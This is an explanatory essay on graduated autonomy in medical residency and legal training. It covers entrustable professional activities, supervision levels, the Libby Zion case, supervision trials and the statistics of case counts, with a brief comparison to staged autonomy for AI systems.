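# Graduated autonomy in medical residency and legal articling, and staged autonomy for AI systems

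## Examinations, supervised practice and the licence to work alone

Graduated autonomy is a way of training people for work in which mistakes can injure others. Trainees do real work from an early stage under a qualified person, who supervises them less closely as their record grows. Most countries train doctors this way after medical school, and many train lawyers this way too. Both professions also set examinations, which are static tests in which candidates answer fixed questions away from real work and its consequences. Companies and regulators now release some AI systems in a similar way, called staged autonomy, by expanding what the system may do or reducing human review of it in defined phases.

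### The usual route to a licence

In the United States, each state has at least one medical board that licenses doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards' guide *About Physician Licensure* lists what a board looks at: a medical degree, a national examination, supervised training, and physical, mental and moral fitness. Different people judge each of these. A medical school awards the degree, usually after four years. Most candidates sit the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). According to USMLE's *The Path to Licensure*, students typically take the first two parts in the second and fourth years of medical school and the last in the first year of residency. Senior doctors judge the trainee's work during residency, a supervised post that lasts roughly three to seven years. Finally, the board's staff verify the credentials, check a disciplinary data bank and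 sometimes call the applicant in for an interview.

Doctors often receive their licence partway through supervised training. Every board requires at least one year of postgraduate training, and some require two or three, but most residencies last longer. The FSMB reports that more than a dozen jurisdictions require residents to obtain a full licence before a set point in their training. A doctor can therefore hold an unrestricted licence and still need a senior colleague in the room for an operation.

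The licence also names no specialty, so other people judge whether someone is ready to work unsupervised as a surgeon or a psychiatrist. ACGME, the council that accredits American residencies, requires in its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) that the director of each programme verify at the end of training that the resident has the knowledge, skills and behaviour for autonomous practice. Hospitals then decide for themselves whom to let practise on their premises, which is one reason most doctors also obtain a specialty certificate, although no licensing board requires it.

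Law also relies on degrees, examinations and supervised practice, but gives them different weight than medicine does. A university awards the degree, a professional regulator or a board acting for a court sets the examination, and the regulator or court admits the candidate. Requirements for supervised practice vary most. Most Canadian law graduates complete a period of articling. In England and Wales, future barristers complete a pupillage and future solicitors complete two years of qualifying work experience. Most American states require no supervised practice of lawyers, although they require it of doctors. A law graduate who passes the bar examination and a character review may represent a client alone from the day of admission.

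### What a written question leaves out

Medical educators usually explain the gap with Miller's pyramid, a diagram from 1990. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) recounts that George Miller, an American educator, thought medical schools tested too much of what students knew and too little of how they would behave in a real consultation. The pyramid has four levels. At the bottom, the student "knows" the facts that the work requires, which multiple-choice papers can test. At the second level, the student "knows how" to use the facts, for instance to form a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and examiners test this with essays and clinical problems. At the third level, the student "shows how", typically with an actor playing the patient. The top level is what the doctor "does", which Miller described as "functioning independently in a clinical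 practice" (quoted in *The ASK-SEAT*, a paper on a Chinese assessment scale).

*A competency framework for librarians involved in systematic reviews* applies Miller's pyramid to librarians and divides it across the middle, with cognition below and behaviour above. There is a second division higher up, between showing a skill in an examination and using it in practice. A student facing an actor knows that this is an examination and that the actor has been given a complaint for the student to find, and has no other patient to worry about.

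In a written exam, an examiner might describe a 61-year-old man who has had crushing chest pain for forty minutes, name an abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and ask the candidate to choose the next step from five options. The examiner has already decided that the pain is the problem, collected the findings that matter, left out most of those that do not, and made sure that one of the five options is right.

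A resident who would get the paper question right in twenty seconds can know all the cardiology needed and still fail at any of the steps involved in treating the same man on a ward at 3 a.m. He is in hospital for a broken hip and tells the nurse that he has indigestion. The nurse telephones the resident about three patients and mentions him last. The resident has to decide to get up and see him, suspect a heart problem, order an ECG, and interpret it without the previous one, which nobody can find. The resident then has to wake a senior doctor and remember to check a second blood test at five o'clock, when two new patients have arrived.

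A supervisor who works beside a resident for months repeatedly sees how the resident works, including whether he or she admits forgetting to order a test and how he or she treats a nurse who calls. Examination questions don't sample this behaviour well because someone has selected the problems in advance.

Examinations have strengths, though. Everyone answers comparable questions, the marker need not know whose paper it is, and a few hours of questions can cover diseases that a trainee may never see in a year of night shifts. Supervisors see each trainee with different patients, and they have blind spots and prejudices. Van Enk and ten Cate (2020), in *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, defend personal judgement as a necessary part of assessing doctors but warn that unguided judgement can become arbitrary or discriminatory.

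*Emergency residents' self-perceived readiness for practice* reports the objection that the pyramid is static and so misses the changing conditions of a real workplace. Cruess and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, added a fifth level at the top, "is", for the values and identity of someone who has become a doctor. Written exams are even less able to assess this level than the one below it.

### Supervision and the decision to trust

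Supervision comes in degrees, and American residencies must use a common classification. Under ACGME's definitions, direct supervision means that the supervising doctor is physically present for the key parts of the encounter or, where the specialty allows it, watches live over a video or similar link. With indirect supervision the supervisor is not watching but is immediately available to advise, and can step in to supervise directly. A third and looser arrangement, oversight, means that the supervisor reviews the work and gives feedback after the resident has delivered the care. First-year residents must start under direct supervision. (Educators also use a finer scale of five levels, from observing only to supervising others.)

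The level of supervision depends on the patient as well as the trainee. A resident may handle routine pneumonia with a telephone call, then have a senior at the bedside for the next patient if that patient is sicker or the case more complicated. Throughout, the attending physician, the fully qualified doctor in charge of the patient, keeps ultimate responsibility. ACGME calls this graded authority a core tenet of residency, and the major revision it posted for comment in September 2026, for proposed adoption in July 2028, keeps it as one.

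Educators call the decision to step back from supervising a trainee an entrustment decision, and it differs in kind from a mark. Ten Cate, Tobin and Stokes (2017), in *Bringing competencies closer to day-to-day clinical work through entrustable professional activities*, point out that it combines a judgement of ability with permission to act, and compare it to a driving licence. They also suggest that busy clinicians may answer more reliably when asked whether a trainee can do a task without direct supervision than when asked for a score on a scale, because they usually have a good enough intuitive sense of whether the trainee can.

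Van Enk and ten Cate compare two kinds of entrustment decision. Ad hoc entrustment covers one task on one occasion. The attending weighs how trustworthy the trainee seems, how risky the situation is and how urgent the task is, then lets the trainee proceed. The decision sets no precedent. Summative entrustment gives a resident standing permission to do a kind of task with no supervision, or with a stated amount. Ideally, a committee of people who have worked with the resident makes that decision, using evidence from many occasions and several sources. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (2026) likens the result to a licence restricted to a single activity.

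Van Enk and ten Cate give reasons to doubt that a committee can decide on a standing permission by adding up the daily ones, for example by counting a resident's fifty good days. After an operation, a surgeon may fill in a form that runs from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". The first answer may mean that the resident was clumsy, or that the operating room was running late and the surgeon took over to save time. The last may mean that the resident has mastered the work, or that the night was quiet and nothing tested the resident's skill.

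The risks also differ. A mistaken assessment of a finished operation harms few people, whereas a standing permission removes the person who would have caught the trainee's next mistake, in cases nobody can list in advance. When van Enk and ten Cate wrote, formal assessment in North America recorded only ad hoc decisions, while Dutch programmes were moving towards summative ones. Even in the Netherlands, other departments and hospitals did not always recognise a permission a trainee had earned elsewhere.

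### From apprenticeship to the New York rules

Supervised practice is older than the examination. Ten Cate and colleagues write that doctors learned as apprentices for centuries, and that even after universities began to teach medicine, practitioners outside them did much of the practical teaching. By the middle of the nineteenth century, most Western countries required both a university education and a period of practice. Science then filled a growing share of the medical school curriculum, particularly after the Flexner report of 1910 on American medical education. Specialty training in hospitals changed less, and in the late twentieth century it was still based largely on time served, with unstated objectives and inconsistent assessment.

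Early in the twentieth century, North American residents lived in the hospital, as *Resident duty hours* recounts. Until the reforms, they often worked more than 90 hours a week, in 36-hour shifts. Nobody had to show that a senior doctor was available during those shifts.

In March 1984 Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, entered New York Hospital agitated, with a high fever and an earache. A first-year and a second-year resident examined her, consulted her family's physician by telephone and gave her pethidine, a painkiller, to control her jerking movements. The second-year resident then went to sleep in a nearby building. The first-year resident, who had about 40 patients that night, gave further orders by telephone as Zion grew more agitated. About seven hours after admission her temperature had reached 107.8°F (42°C), and she died. Bertrand Bell, the doctor who later led the state's inquiry,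 wrote in *Reconsideration of the New York State Laws Rationalizing the Supervision* (2003) that the attending physician never saw her.

Doctors now generally blame her death on an interaction between pethidine and the antidepressant she was taking. A better examination of doctors' knowledge probably would not have saved her, since several heads of medicine at prominent medical schools testified that they had never heard of the interaction. A senior doctor at the bedside might also have missed it, but could have noticed that she had been getting worse for hours.

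The courts did not settle the cause of death. In 1986 a grand jury declined to indict anyone but criticised the system, above all for letting inexperienced doctors treat seriously ill patients without consulting a senior in person. An appeals court cleared the two residents' records in 1991. In 1995 a civil jury found that they and the family's physician had contributed to the death by prescribing the wrong drug. It also thought the hospital negligent for leaving one resident with 40 patients, but did not think that this had contributed directly to the death. The case is therefore weak evidence that tired or unsupervised residents kill patients, and it was influential because it showed what an ordinary night in a teaching hospital was like.

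Bell's committee issued its report in October 1987, and in July 1989 New York became the first state to limit residents' hours, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N.Y. Is First State to Limit Hours for Interns, Residents*. The rules capped the working week at 80 hours, averaged over four weeks, and scheduled shifts at 24 hours. Bell recalls working out the figure of 80 with two friends on the porch of a beach house, looking for a number that the medical establishment might accept and that would give residents some relief.

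The rules also required attending-level supervision on site, day and night. IPRO's *Hospital Compliance* (2012), a guide from the organisation that inspects hospitals for the state, describes an exception. A trainee who is in the final year or has at least three years of training may supervise routine care if the patient's own attending is immediately available by telephone and can readily come in. The supervision rule therefore relies on graduated autonomy, since it gives senior trainees a responsibility that junior trainees don't have.

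Bell complained that everyone then argued about hours, although the grand jury and the committee had cared most about supervision. Compliance was poor with both the hours and supervision requirements. A state survey of a dozen teaching hospitals in 1998 found gross violations, and *Perceptions of Fatigue and Safety Climate Pertaining to Residency Duty-Hour Restrictions* reports that only 60% of New York teaching hospitals were in compliance by 2002. Bell describes a man who died at Mount Sinai Hospital after giving part of his liver to his brother. One first-year resident was looking after him and 36 other patients.

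The accrediting council adopted the 80-hour week nationally in 2003. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* reports that the council cut first-year residents' shifts to 16 hours in 2011, then allowed up to 28 hours in 2017, after randomised trials in which longer shifts made little difference to patient safety or burnout.

Critics of the New York rules feared that they would weaken residents' training. In *The Bell Commission*, Holzman and Barnett (2000) argue that the most skilled doctors are those who have cared for the widest range of patients, and that a resident who goes home on schedule loses the chance to follow an illness through. They want more senior doctors present, but object that the rules treat a supervisor mainly as someone who prevents mistakes, when in an apprenticeship the supervisor is also the teacher and the model. Eleven years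 after the law, they knew of no publication on what the changes in supervision had achieved.

Bell replies that tired people learn badly, and that the number of hours or cases matters less than whether the resident, with a helpful senior at hand, has learned to operate independently. A more awkward objection had come up at the hearings, because supervision protects patients only as far as the supervisor can recognise bad work. A prominent internist told the committee that senior doctors lose their technical skills through disuse, so a third- or fourth-year resident is often better placed than they are to help a junior in trouble.

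The quarrel arises because patients in the hospital tonight are safer with an experienced doctor close by, while the patients a resident will treat in ten years need a doctor who has already made decisions alone. Graduated autonomy is meant to serve both groups, and it depends on someone reading the trainee's record correctly.

### Two questions about a supervised record

The chest pain example suggests what a supervised record certifies that an examination does not, but it is only an illustration. Evidence is needed to establish whether months of observed work predict how a doctor's later patients fare, and whether they predict it better than examination marks do.

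Another question is whether the same inference is sound for an AI system. A committee that lets a resident work alone assumes that the resident will be much the same person next month and will keep behaving well without supervision. It also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and that the resident will notice when one does not and ask for help. A company can replace an AI system overnight, and one decision to trust the system may apply to thousands of copies. However, reviewers can check far more of the system's decisions than any resident makes in training, and can run the same version again on the same cases.

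The evidence on people comes from teaching hospitals, law offices in Canada and England, Oregon's alternative to the bar examination, and simulators of rare emergencies. The evidence on AI comes from robotaxis that began with safety drivers, a Utah trial in which doctors check an AI's prescription renewals, proposals to license clinical AI, and AI agents in legal and office work.

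## How teaching hospitals decide that a resident may act unsupervised

Older training programmes mostly counted time served, but around 2000 medical educators began to define the end of training by what a doctor could do. They wrote lists of competencies, meaning the knowledge, skills and attitudes of a good doctor. Canada's list, CanMEDS, sorts them into seven roles. Supervisors found such lists hard to use. A surgeon who has just watched a resident remove a gallbladder can judge how well the resident did the operation, but will find it much harder to score the resident out of five for "collaboration".

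In 2005, Olle ten Cate, an educator at University Medical Center Utrecht, proposed that supervisors decide whether to entrust a trainee with a particular piece of work, a decision they already made every day. He called such a piece of work an entrustable professional activity (EPA), a unit of practice that a supervisor can hand over completely once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised.

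### How educators write an EPA

An EPA is a unit of work, and competencies are the abilities a person needs to do it. Ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)*, suggest that a few members of a specialty go through a typical week, pick out the units of work, and mark on a grid which competencies each one needs. Taking a patient's history, for instance, needs both medical knowledge and skill in talking to people, so a supervisor should look for both before accepting a trainee's history without checking it.

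An entrustable professional activity (EPA) also has to be real work rather than an exercise. Ten Cate and Taylor (2021), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, offer the rough test that nobody has to check the result again. A student nurse who takes a temperature and enters it in the record is performing a very small EPA. A medical student who lists possible diagnoses is only doing an exercise, even if it is useful, because a doctor will always review the list.

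Ten Cate and Taylor recommend a written description in eight parts. The entries below are an invented example for a hospital that wants its residents to manage ordinary births.

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Managing uncomplicated births |
| Specification and limitations | Care from admission in labour until two hours after delivery. One baby, head down, at 37 weeks or later. Excludes forceps, vacuum delivery and women who have had a caesarean |
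| Risks in case of failure | Heavy bleeding, a baby short of oxygen, a shoulder stuck behind the pelvic bone |
| Most relevant competencies | Medical expertise, communication, collaboration |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | The national guideline on labour, a skills test on bleeding and stuck shoulders, calm under pressure, 40 supervised births |
| Sources of information | Ten short observations by at least four people, two case discussions, reports from midwives, a check of 20 charts |
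| Level expected at each stage | Level 3 after six months, level 4 after a year |
| Expiry | Twelve months without attending a birth |

The title of an entrustable professional activity (EPA) uses a plural because the permission covers future patients as well as the current one. The entry on risks is for the assessors. Ten Cate and Taylor write that supervisors facing a hard decision too often think only of its effect on the trainee, and that spelling out the possible harm brings the patient into the discussion. The last entry allows for skills that fade. A doctor who has let an EPA lapse can give up that activity or return to supervision for a while.

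### The five supervision levels

An entrustment decision sets a resident's level of supervision. *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (Ten Cate, Hart and colleagues, 2016) describes five levels.

| Level | What the trainee may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe, then gradually begin to do parts of the activity | Carries out the activity |
| 2 | Do the whole activity under direct supervision | Watches from inside the room and can take over at any time |
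| 3 | Do the whole activity under indirect supervision | Stays out of the room but can arrive within minutes or advise by telephone. Checks all the trainee's findings at first, later only the key ones, and in the end none |
| 4 | Do the activity unsupervised | Is not available at short notice. Hears the trainee's report the same day or the next |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees in the activity | Has first confirmed that the trainee can supervise |

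Levels 2 and 3 correspond roughly to direct and indirect supervision in the American accreditation rules, and level 4 to what those rules call oversight. A resident can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another on the same shift. A resident at level 4 is "unsupervised" only in the sense that a teacher no longer watches closely, since the department still oversees the resident's work. Ten Cate and his co-authors want residents to reach this level before they qualify, so that they first work alone where somebody will still go over the case with them the next morning.

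### One resident's record

Hospitals base a lasting permission on watching the trainee, talking with them and looking at the results of their work. The following invented record illustrates the method. Visser is a first-year resident in obstetrics at a Dutch general hospital.

In October Visser watches three births. She then delivers babies with an obstetrician or a senior midwife in the room. When there is time, the supervisor fills in a short form afterwards, with the level Visser seems ready for and a sentence explaining why. By early March she has managed 34 births and collected eight forms. Six recommend level 3. The other two are from before Christmas, when she pulled on the umbilical cord too soon.

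An obstetrician then holds a case discussion with her, which educators call an entrustment-based discussion. The obstetrician asks whether she knows what to do, whether she has the background knowledge, whether she is aware of the risks, and what she would do if the patient or the findings were unusual. Visser does well until the last question. Asked about a baby's stuck shoulder, she lists the manoeuvres in the right order but forgets to say that she would call for help first. She practises on a mannequin and repeats the discussion two weeks later. The competency committee, a group of senior staff who review every resident's file, then moves her to level 3.

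By September she has managed 61 births and has five more forms, all recommending level 4. She has met every number in the description. But two of the six midwives who report on her have worked with her mostly at night, and both write that she tends to underestimate bleeding. A committee member reviews 20 of her charts and finds four in which the next day's blood test suggests a much larger loss than she recorded. The committee keeps her at level 3 and asks her to weigh the blood loss instead of judging it by eye. It grants level 4 in November, after 15 more births with accurate figures and two early calls to the obstetrician.

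The supervisors who filled in the forms had not been careless, but they had mostly seen daytime births that went well, and a doctor at the bedside watches the bleeding out of habit. The night midwives and the charts covered what the supervisors had missed, which is why hospitals use several kinds of evidence.

Visser can now manage an uncomplicated birth at night while the obstetrician sleeps at home. Her permission doesn't cover complicated births, so she has to call the obstetrician if complications develop. If she later moves to a referral centre where most births are complicated, ten Cate and Taylor would expect her to work at level 2 or 3 again for a time.

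The amount of evidence needed varies by activity, and ten Cate and Taylor give no general figure. For most of the smaller EPAs in its clerkships, Utrecht's medical school asks students for two recent satisfactory discussions and two recent satisfactory observations, where satisfactory means ready for indirect supervision. A minimum number of procedures can be a reasonable entry requirement, but it cannot replace observation. Ten Cate and Taylor have seen committees simply add up the forms, which they call a "calculation of competence", and they think this harmed both the learning and the decisions.

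### What moves a supervisor

Before any committee meets, supervisors have made hundreds of ad hoc decisions about whether to trust the resident with a task, and these depend partly on the supervisor and the case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) explains these decisions with a model that the organisational psychologist Roger Mayer and two colleagues published in 1995. Mayer's group defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. A supervisor's trust depends on the trainee's ability, good intentions and integrity, and on how readily the supervisor trusts people in general. The supervisor steps back only if that trust outweighs the risk of the case.

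Supervisors consider a trainee's reliability, honesty and readiness to ask for help as well as skill, but their judgments vary widely. In a study cited by ten Cate and colleagues (2016), anaesthetists gave very different estimates of when residents would be ready to perform six critical procedures alone. A supervisor whose earlier trainee made a serious error may give the next one less autonomy. The decision also depends on how complex and urgent the task is, how ill the patient is and what the patient wants. Parents' preferences, for example, influence how much paediatricians let trainees do. The time of day, staffing and how busy the ward is also matter. Holzhausen and colleagues point out that a supervisor may give an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is available.

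The decision also depends on how long the supervisor has known the resident. When they first meet, the supervisor has only the resident's diploma to go on. Within an hour the supervisor has formed a first impression, which can influence every later judgment of the resident. Trust based on long experience takes more time, and may never develop in a hospital where residents change wards every few weeks.

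A committee making a lasting decision should set all this aside and consider only the trainee. This is hard because most of its evidence is judgements supervisors made under these influences. In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) want hospitals to keep prejudice out by training the assessors and having several people share the decision.

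### Adoption in surgery and other specialties

The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, became interested in EPAs in 2016, according to Sarosi, Barry and colleagues. It started using them in general surgery residencies in July 2023, with 18 activities. Supervisors and residents record each assessment in a phone app. According to an update from SAGES (2025), a surgical society, they had submitted more than 525,000 assessments by October 2025 (over 19,000 a month). In *EPAs for General Surgery*, the board tells programmes to assess every resident on every rotation and to train all their teaching staff as assessors. Residents who apply to take the board's written examination in 2028 must submit a profile covering all the EPAs.

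Other specialties are moving the same way, according to a September 2026 report by the umbrella body for American specialty boards (ABMS, 2026). The paediatrics board has written twelve general EPAs and also plans to use them in certification by 2028. Eighty paediatric residencies are trying out an app. Family medicine has 15 "core outcomes" that resemble EPAs. From June 2026, programme directors had to vouch for 14 of them, with advice from their competency committees. Orthopaedic surgery has its own system, in which residents ask supervisors to assess their professional behaviour and individual operations.

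This is only part of what ten Cate proposed. The American boards want the assessments as evidence for a certificate at the end of training. Before then, a surgical resident with an excellent profile for gallbladder operations gets no standing permission from the board to do them alone. It's also too early to say whether the profiles identify the right people. The first general surgery residents trained under the system will graduate in 2028, and ABMS says the research group that will study the effect on patients is still being formed.

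Canada started earlier, in 2017, when the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada began to introduce Competence by Design, a national programme built around EPAs. Residents have complained about the burden of assessment, especially the time they spend asking busy supervisors to complete forms. Touchie and ten Cate (2016), in *The promise, perils, problems and progress of competency-based medical education*, had already acknowledged that critics of the wider movement had legitimate reservations.

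Ten Cate and Taylor mention an app that reduces the work by letting supervisors complete a useful assessment in just over a minute. But the burden may also make the forms less reliable. If residents have to collect a certain number and can choose when to ask, they have good reason to ask a friendly supervisor after an operation that went well.

### Disagreement and leniency among raters

In 2016, Ten Cate and colleagues listed the known problems of workplace assessment. Raters are lenient, use only part of the scale, let one good quality colour their view of the others, and leave weaknesses out of the record. Two raters often disagree about the same trainee, and the same rater may judge a trainee differently on another day. By one estimate, an assessor would need as many as 50 short observations to reach a reasonably reliable score.

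Fifty is far more than the two observations and two discussions Utrecht requires of its students. The comparison is a little unfair, because a supervisor stays close by after the Utrecht decision and can correct mistakes, and the two discussions add a different kind of evidence. But it suggests that a few forms are a weak basis for letting someone work alone.

Programmes can ask surgeons how much supervision a trainee needs instead of asking for a score. They can also collect more forms, which helps up to a point. Differences between strict and generous surgeons tend to cancel out over many assessments, but leniency that most surgeons share does not, so a large database of lenient ratings will give a precise estimate that is too high. Leniency also affects the final decision, since programmes tend to promote struggling trainees when they lack enough evidence to justify holding them back.

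### A trial of closer supervision

All of this assumes that how closely a senior doctor (the attending) supervises residents matters to patients. *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) reports a randomised trial that tested this on the general medical wards at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, over nine months from September 2015. Under standard supervision, the attending saw new patients with the residents and discussed the others with them later in the day. Under increased supervision, the attending also joined the residents' morning work rounds, when they visit the patients already on the ward. Each of 22 attendings worked both ways in two-week blocks, in random order, so that the researchers could compare the two levels of supervision under the same attending.

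Five nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs for anything that had gone wrong (Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry record, 2017). Four doctors who did not know which kind of supervision each patient had received then decided which incidents were errors. The analysis covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). In the table, P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if supervision had no effect.

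| Measure | Standard | Increased | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 | 0.21 |
| Preventable harm to patients, per 1,000 patient-days | 80 | 70.9 | 0.36 |
| Minutes spent discussing established patients | 202 | 202 | 0.99 |
| Minutes for which interns spoke | 64 | 55 | 0.008 |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% | 0.001 |
| Senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% | below 0.001 |
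| Attendings who rated the quality of care well | 80% | 100% | 0.04 |

Interns (first-year residents) spoke about 14% less when an attending was present, and fewer of them felt efficient (55%, compared with 73% without an attending). Attendings thought patients got better care when they came along, but the error count doesn't show whether they were right.

Trade publications were more definite. Healio, for example, ran the headline *Increased physician supervision does not reduce medical errors* (2018), which the trial can't support. The error rate was 15% lower with closer supervision. Jason Frank, who reviewed the paper for a Canadian podcast on medical education, notes that the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 40%, a figure taken from a study of how paediatricians hand over patients. A trial of that size would usually miss a real improvement of 15%. If the improvement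 was real, it came to about one fewer error per 60 patient-days, or one every three days on a ward of 20 patients. But Frank also reports in *See One, Do One, Call Me Later* that nearly all the harm was minor, and that length of stay and transfers to intensive care were essentially the same.

The trial also provides little evidence about residents who have no senior at hand. Attendings in both groups saw every new patient and were available afterwards. They were among the hospital's top-rated teachers, and the researchers avoided the summer months, when new interns arrive. So the finding applies to adding supervision where there is already a good deal of it, in one well-staffed hospital.

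*Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* compares patients in three Taiwanese emergency departments by how long a resident treated them alone. Patients whose resident worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes were no more likely to die within seven days, or to return within 72 hours, than those whose resident did so for less than 30 minutes. Beyond 120 minutes, more patients returned and their care cost more. The study did not assign patients at random, though, and a department too busy to send a senior doctor within two hours may be giving worse care in other ways.

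### Who bears the risk

Teachers give residents responsibility because people learn from tasks slightly beyond what they have mastered. Ten Cate and colleagues acknowledge in the 2016 paper that a trainee doing something new may do it imperfectly, and that a supervisor who allows this accepts some risk. The supervisor may have to answer for a mistake, but the patient suffers the injury. Most patients haven't chosen to be treated by a learner and can't judge whether this one is ready. Gin and colleagues say that patients start out trusting trainees, and that entrustment decisions are partly meant to make sure this trust is justified.

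Constant supervision would shift some of that risk to the resident's future patients. According to the 2016 paper, supervision has grown so close over recent decades that many trainees hardly experience full responsibility before they qualify. It cites a survey of the directors of surgical fellowships, the further training that many surgeons take after residency. The directors thought new arrivals were in many respects not ready even for a fellowship.

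According to research summarised in *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment*, residents who are left alone too much feel abandoned, and those who are watched too closely feel distrusted and may stop raising concerns on rounds. Their silence could also harm patients.

Finn's trial counted errors among patients on the ward at the time, but its only evidence on learning was how long interns spoke and how they felt. Frank objects that the trial did not measure teaching. An intern who says less while an experienced doctor reasons aloud might be learning more. To find out, researchers would have to follow the residents into independent practice and track their patients' outcomes.

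## What case counts, ratings and examination scores predict about patient outcomes

American researchers have followed residents into independent practice by linking records from different organisations. Training programmes log surgical residents' operations and send ratings of every resident to ACGME, the accrediting council. Examination boards hold the scores, and insurers and state agencies have records of what later happened to the doctors' patients. Researchers can use these records to test the claim that supervised training shows something an examination misses. Some of the results cast doubt on trusting a supervisor's judgement more than a written examination.

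### Minimum numbers of operations

General surgery has a minimum case volume, the number of real cases a trainee must handle under supervision. ACGME's *Program Requirements for Graduate Medical Education in General Surgery including FAQs* (2026) sets it at 850 major operations over five years. Residents must perform 200 of these in their chief year, normally the last, and must guide a junior colleague through 25. An earlier list, ACGME's *Defined Category Minimum Numbers for General Surgery Residents and Credit Role* (2019), requires at least 85 hernia repairs, 85 operations on the gallbladder and bile ducts and 40 on the appendix, but only five on the liver and five on the pancreas.

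Residents may count an operation towards the 850 only if they played a significant part in confirming the diagnosis, preparing the patient, choosing and carrying out the operation, and directing the care afterwards. An operation counts the same whether the attending talked the resident through every stitch or watched in silence. Partly for this reason, ACGME also requires residents to show before they finish that they can do common operations with the supervisor outside the room.

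Case minimums make sense because surgeons get better with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly (a learning curve). In *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak*, researchers scored videos of the step in a robotic pancreas operation where the surgeon joins the bile duct to the bowel. The surgeons were new to the operation, and about 7% of patients had a bile leak afterwards. Higher scores predicted fewer leaks, and the risk fell as the surgeons gained experience.

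A learning curve can't give one case count that suits every resident, because people learn at different speeds. *Relationship of procedural numbers with meaningful procedural autonomy in general surgery residents* (2017) compares each resident's case count for five common operations at 14 American programmes with the autonomy that supervisors allowed, and concludes that a target number is a poor guide to competence.

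### How often finishing residents operate alone

The same 14 programmes tested a phone-based rating system called SIMPL (System for Improving and Measuring Procedural Learning). MDedge's *Study identifies gaps in surgical trainees’ readiness* reports that Brian George, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, presented the results to the American Surgical Association. He and his colleagues published them in 2017. Straight after an operation, the attending rated the resident's performance and, on a separate scale, how much guidance the resident had received. 444 surgeons rated 536 residents after 10,130 operations.

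Surgeons considered first-year residents ready for practice in 12% of core operations, the ones every general surgeon should be able to do, and final-year residents in 77%. George and colleagues estimated that in the last week of training, a typical resident doing an average core operation on an average patient would have a 90.5% chance of a competent rating. The chance fell to 84.6% with a more complex patient and below 80% for the harder core operations. Surgeons who had just watched such a resident would therefore fairly often withhold their approval, days before the resident became free to operate without them. The estimate is for one operation by a typical resident, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of graduates are incompetent.

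Residents' autonomy lagged behind their skill. George's group found that attendings supervised without helping in only a third of cases when residents in their last six months of training performed five of the most common core operations. For harder operations, *SIMPL data, complex procedures* puts the chance that a chief resident works with real autonomy at 45% for surgery on the gullet and stomach and 51% for weight-loss surgery. Case complexity made no difference to autonomy, but about a third of the variation came from differences between residency programmes, so autonomy ratings partly reflect the teachers.

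British surgeons let trainees operate unsupervised sooner than American surgeons do. According to *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training*, final-year trainees did 56.5% of their groin hernia repairs unsupervised. At one American hospital, about 40% of the teaching surgeons said that trainees could not do this operation independently at any stage. British training takes longer, which may explain some of the difference.

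Surgeons also disagree about how ready graduates are. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) describes an American College of Surgeons survey in which 90% of younger surgeons thought they had been prepared for independent work. Older respondents thought more than half of their younger colleagues had not been prepared.

### The rule of three

A committee might prefer to judge residents by results rather than opinions. If a resident has done 100 operations and none has gone seriously wrong, the rule of three gives the highest failure rate consistent with that record.

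Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one operation. Assume that it is the same every time and that one operation doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* operations without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

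*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 operations without a failure, a resident's true failure rate may still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it may be as high as 0.3%. These are 95% confidence limits, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a run of that length without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. They differ from the probability that the resident is safe, which also depends on what the committee knew beforehand.

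The table uses the exact equation because the shortcut is inaccurate for very small numbers. Its last column shows how likely a clean record is when a disaster happens in one case in 10,000.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of seeing no disaster if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the minimum for liver operations) | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
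| 850 (the minimum for all major operations) | 0.35% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A hundred clean cases are good evidence against gross incompetence, because a resident who failed one time in ten would have less than one chance in 30,000 of such a record. But they prove very little about rare disasters. If a careful surgeon causes a fatal injury once in 10,000 operations and a careless one does so once in 1,000, the careful surgeon has a 99% chance of a clean record over 100 operations and the careless one 90%, so a committee could hardly tell them apart. Even over 1,000 operations, the careless surgeon would have a clean record more than a third of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases, or 35 times as many as a surgical resident has to do.

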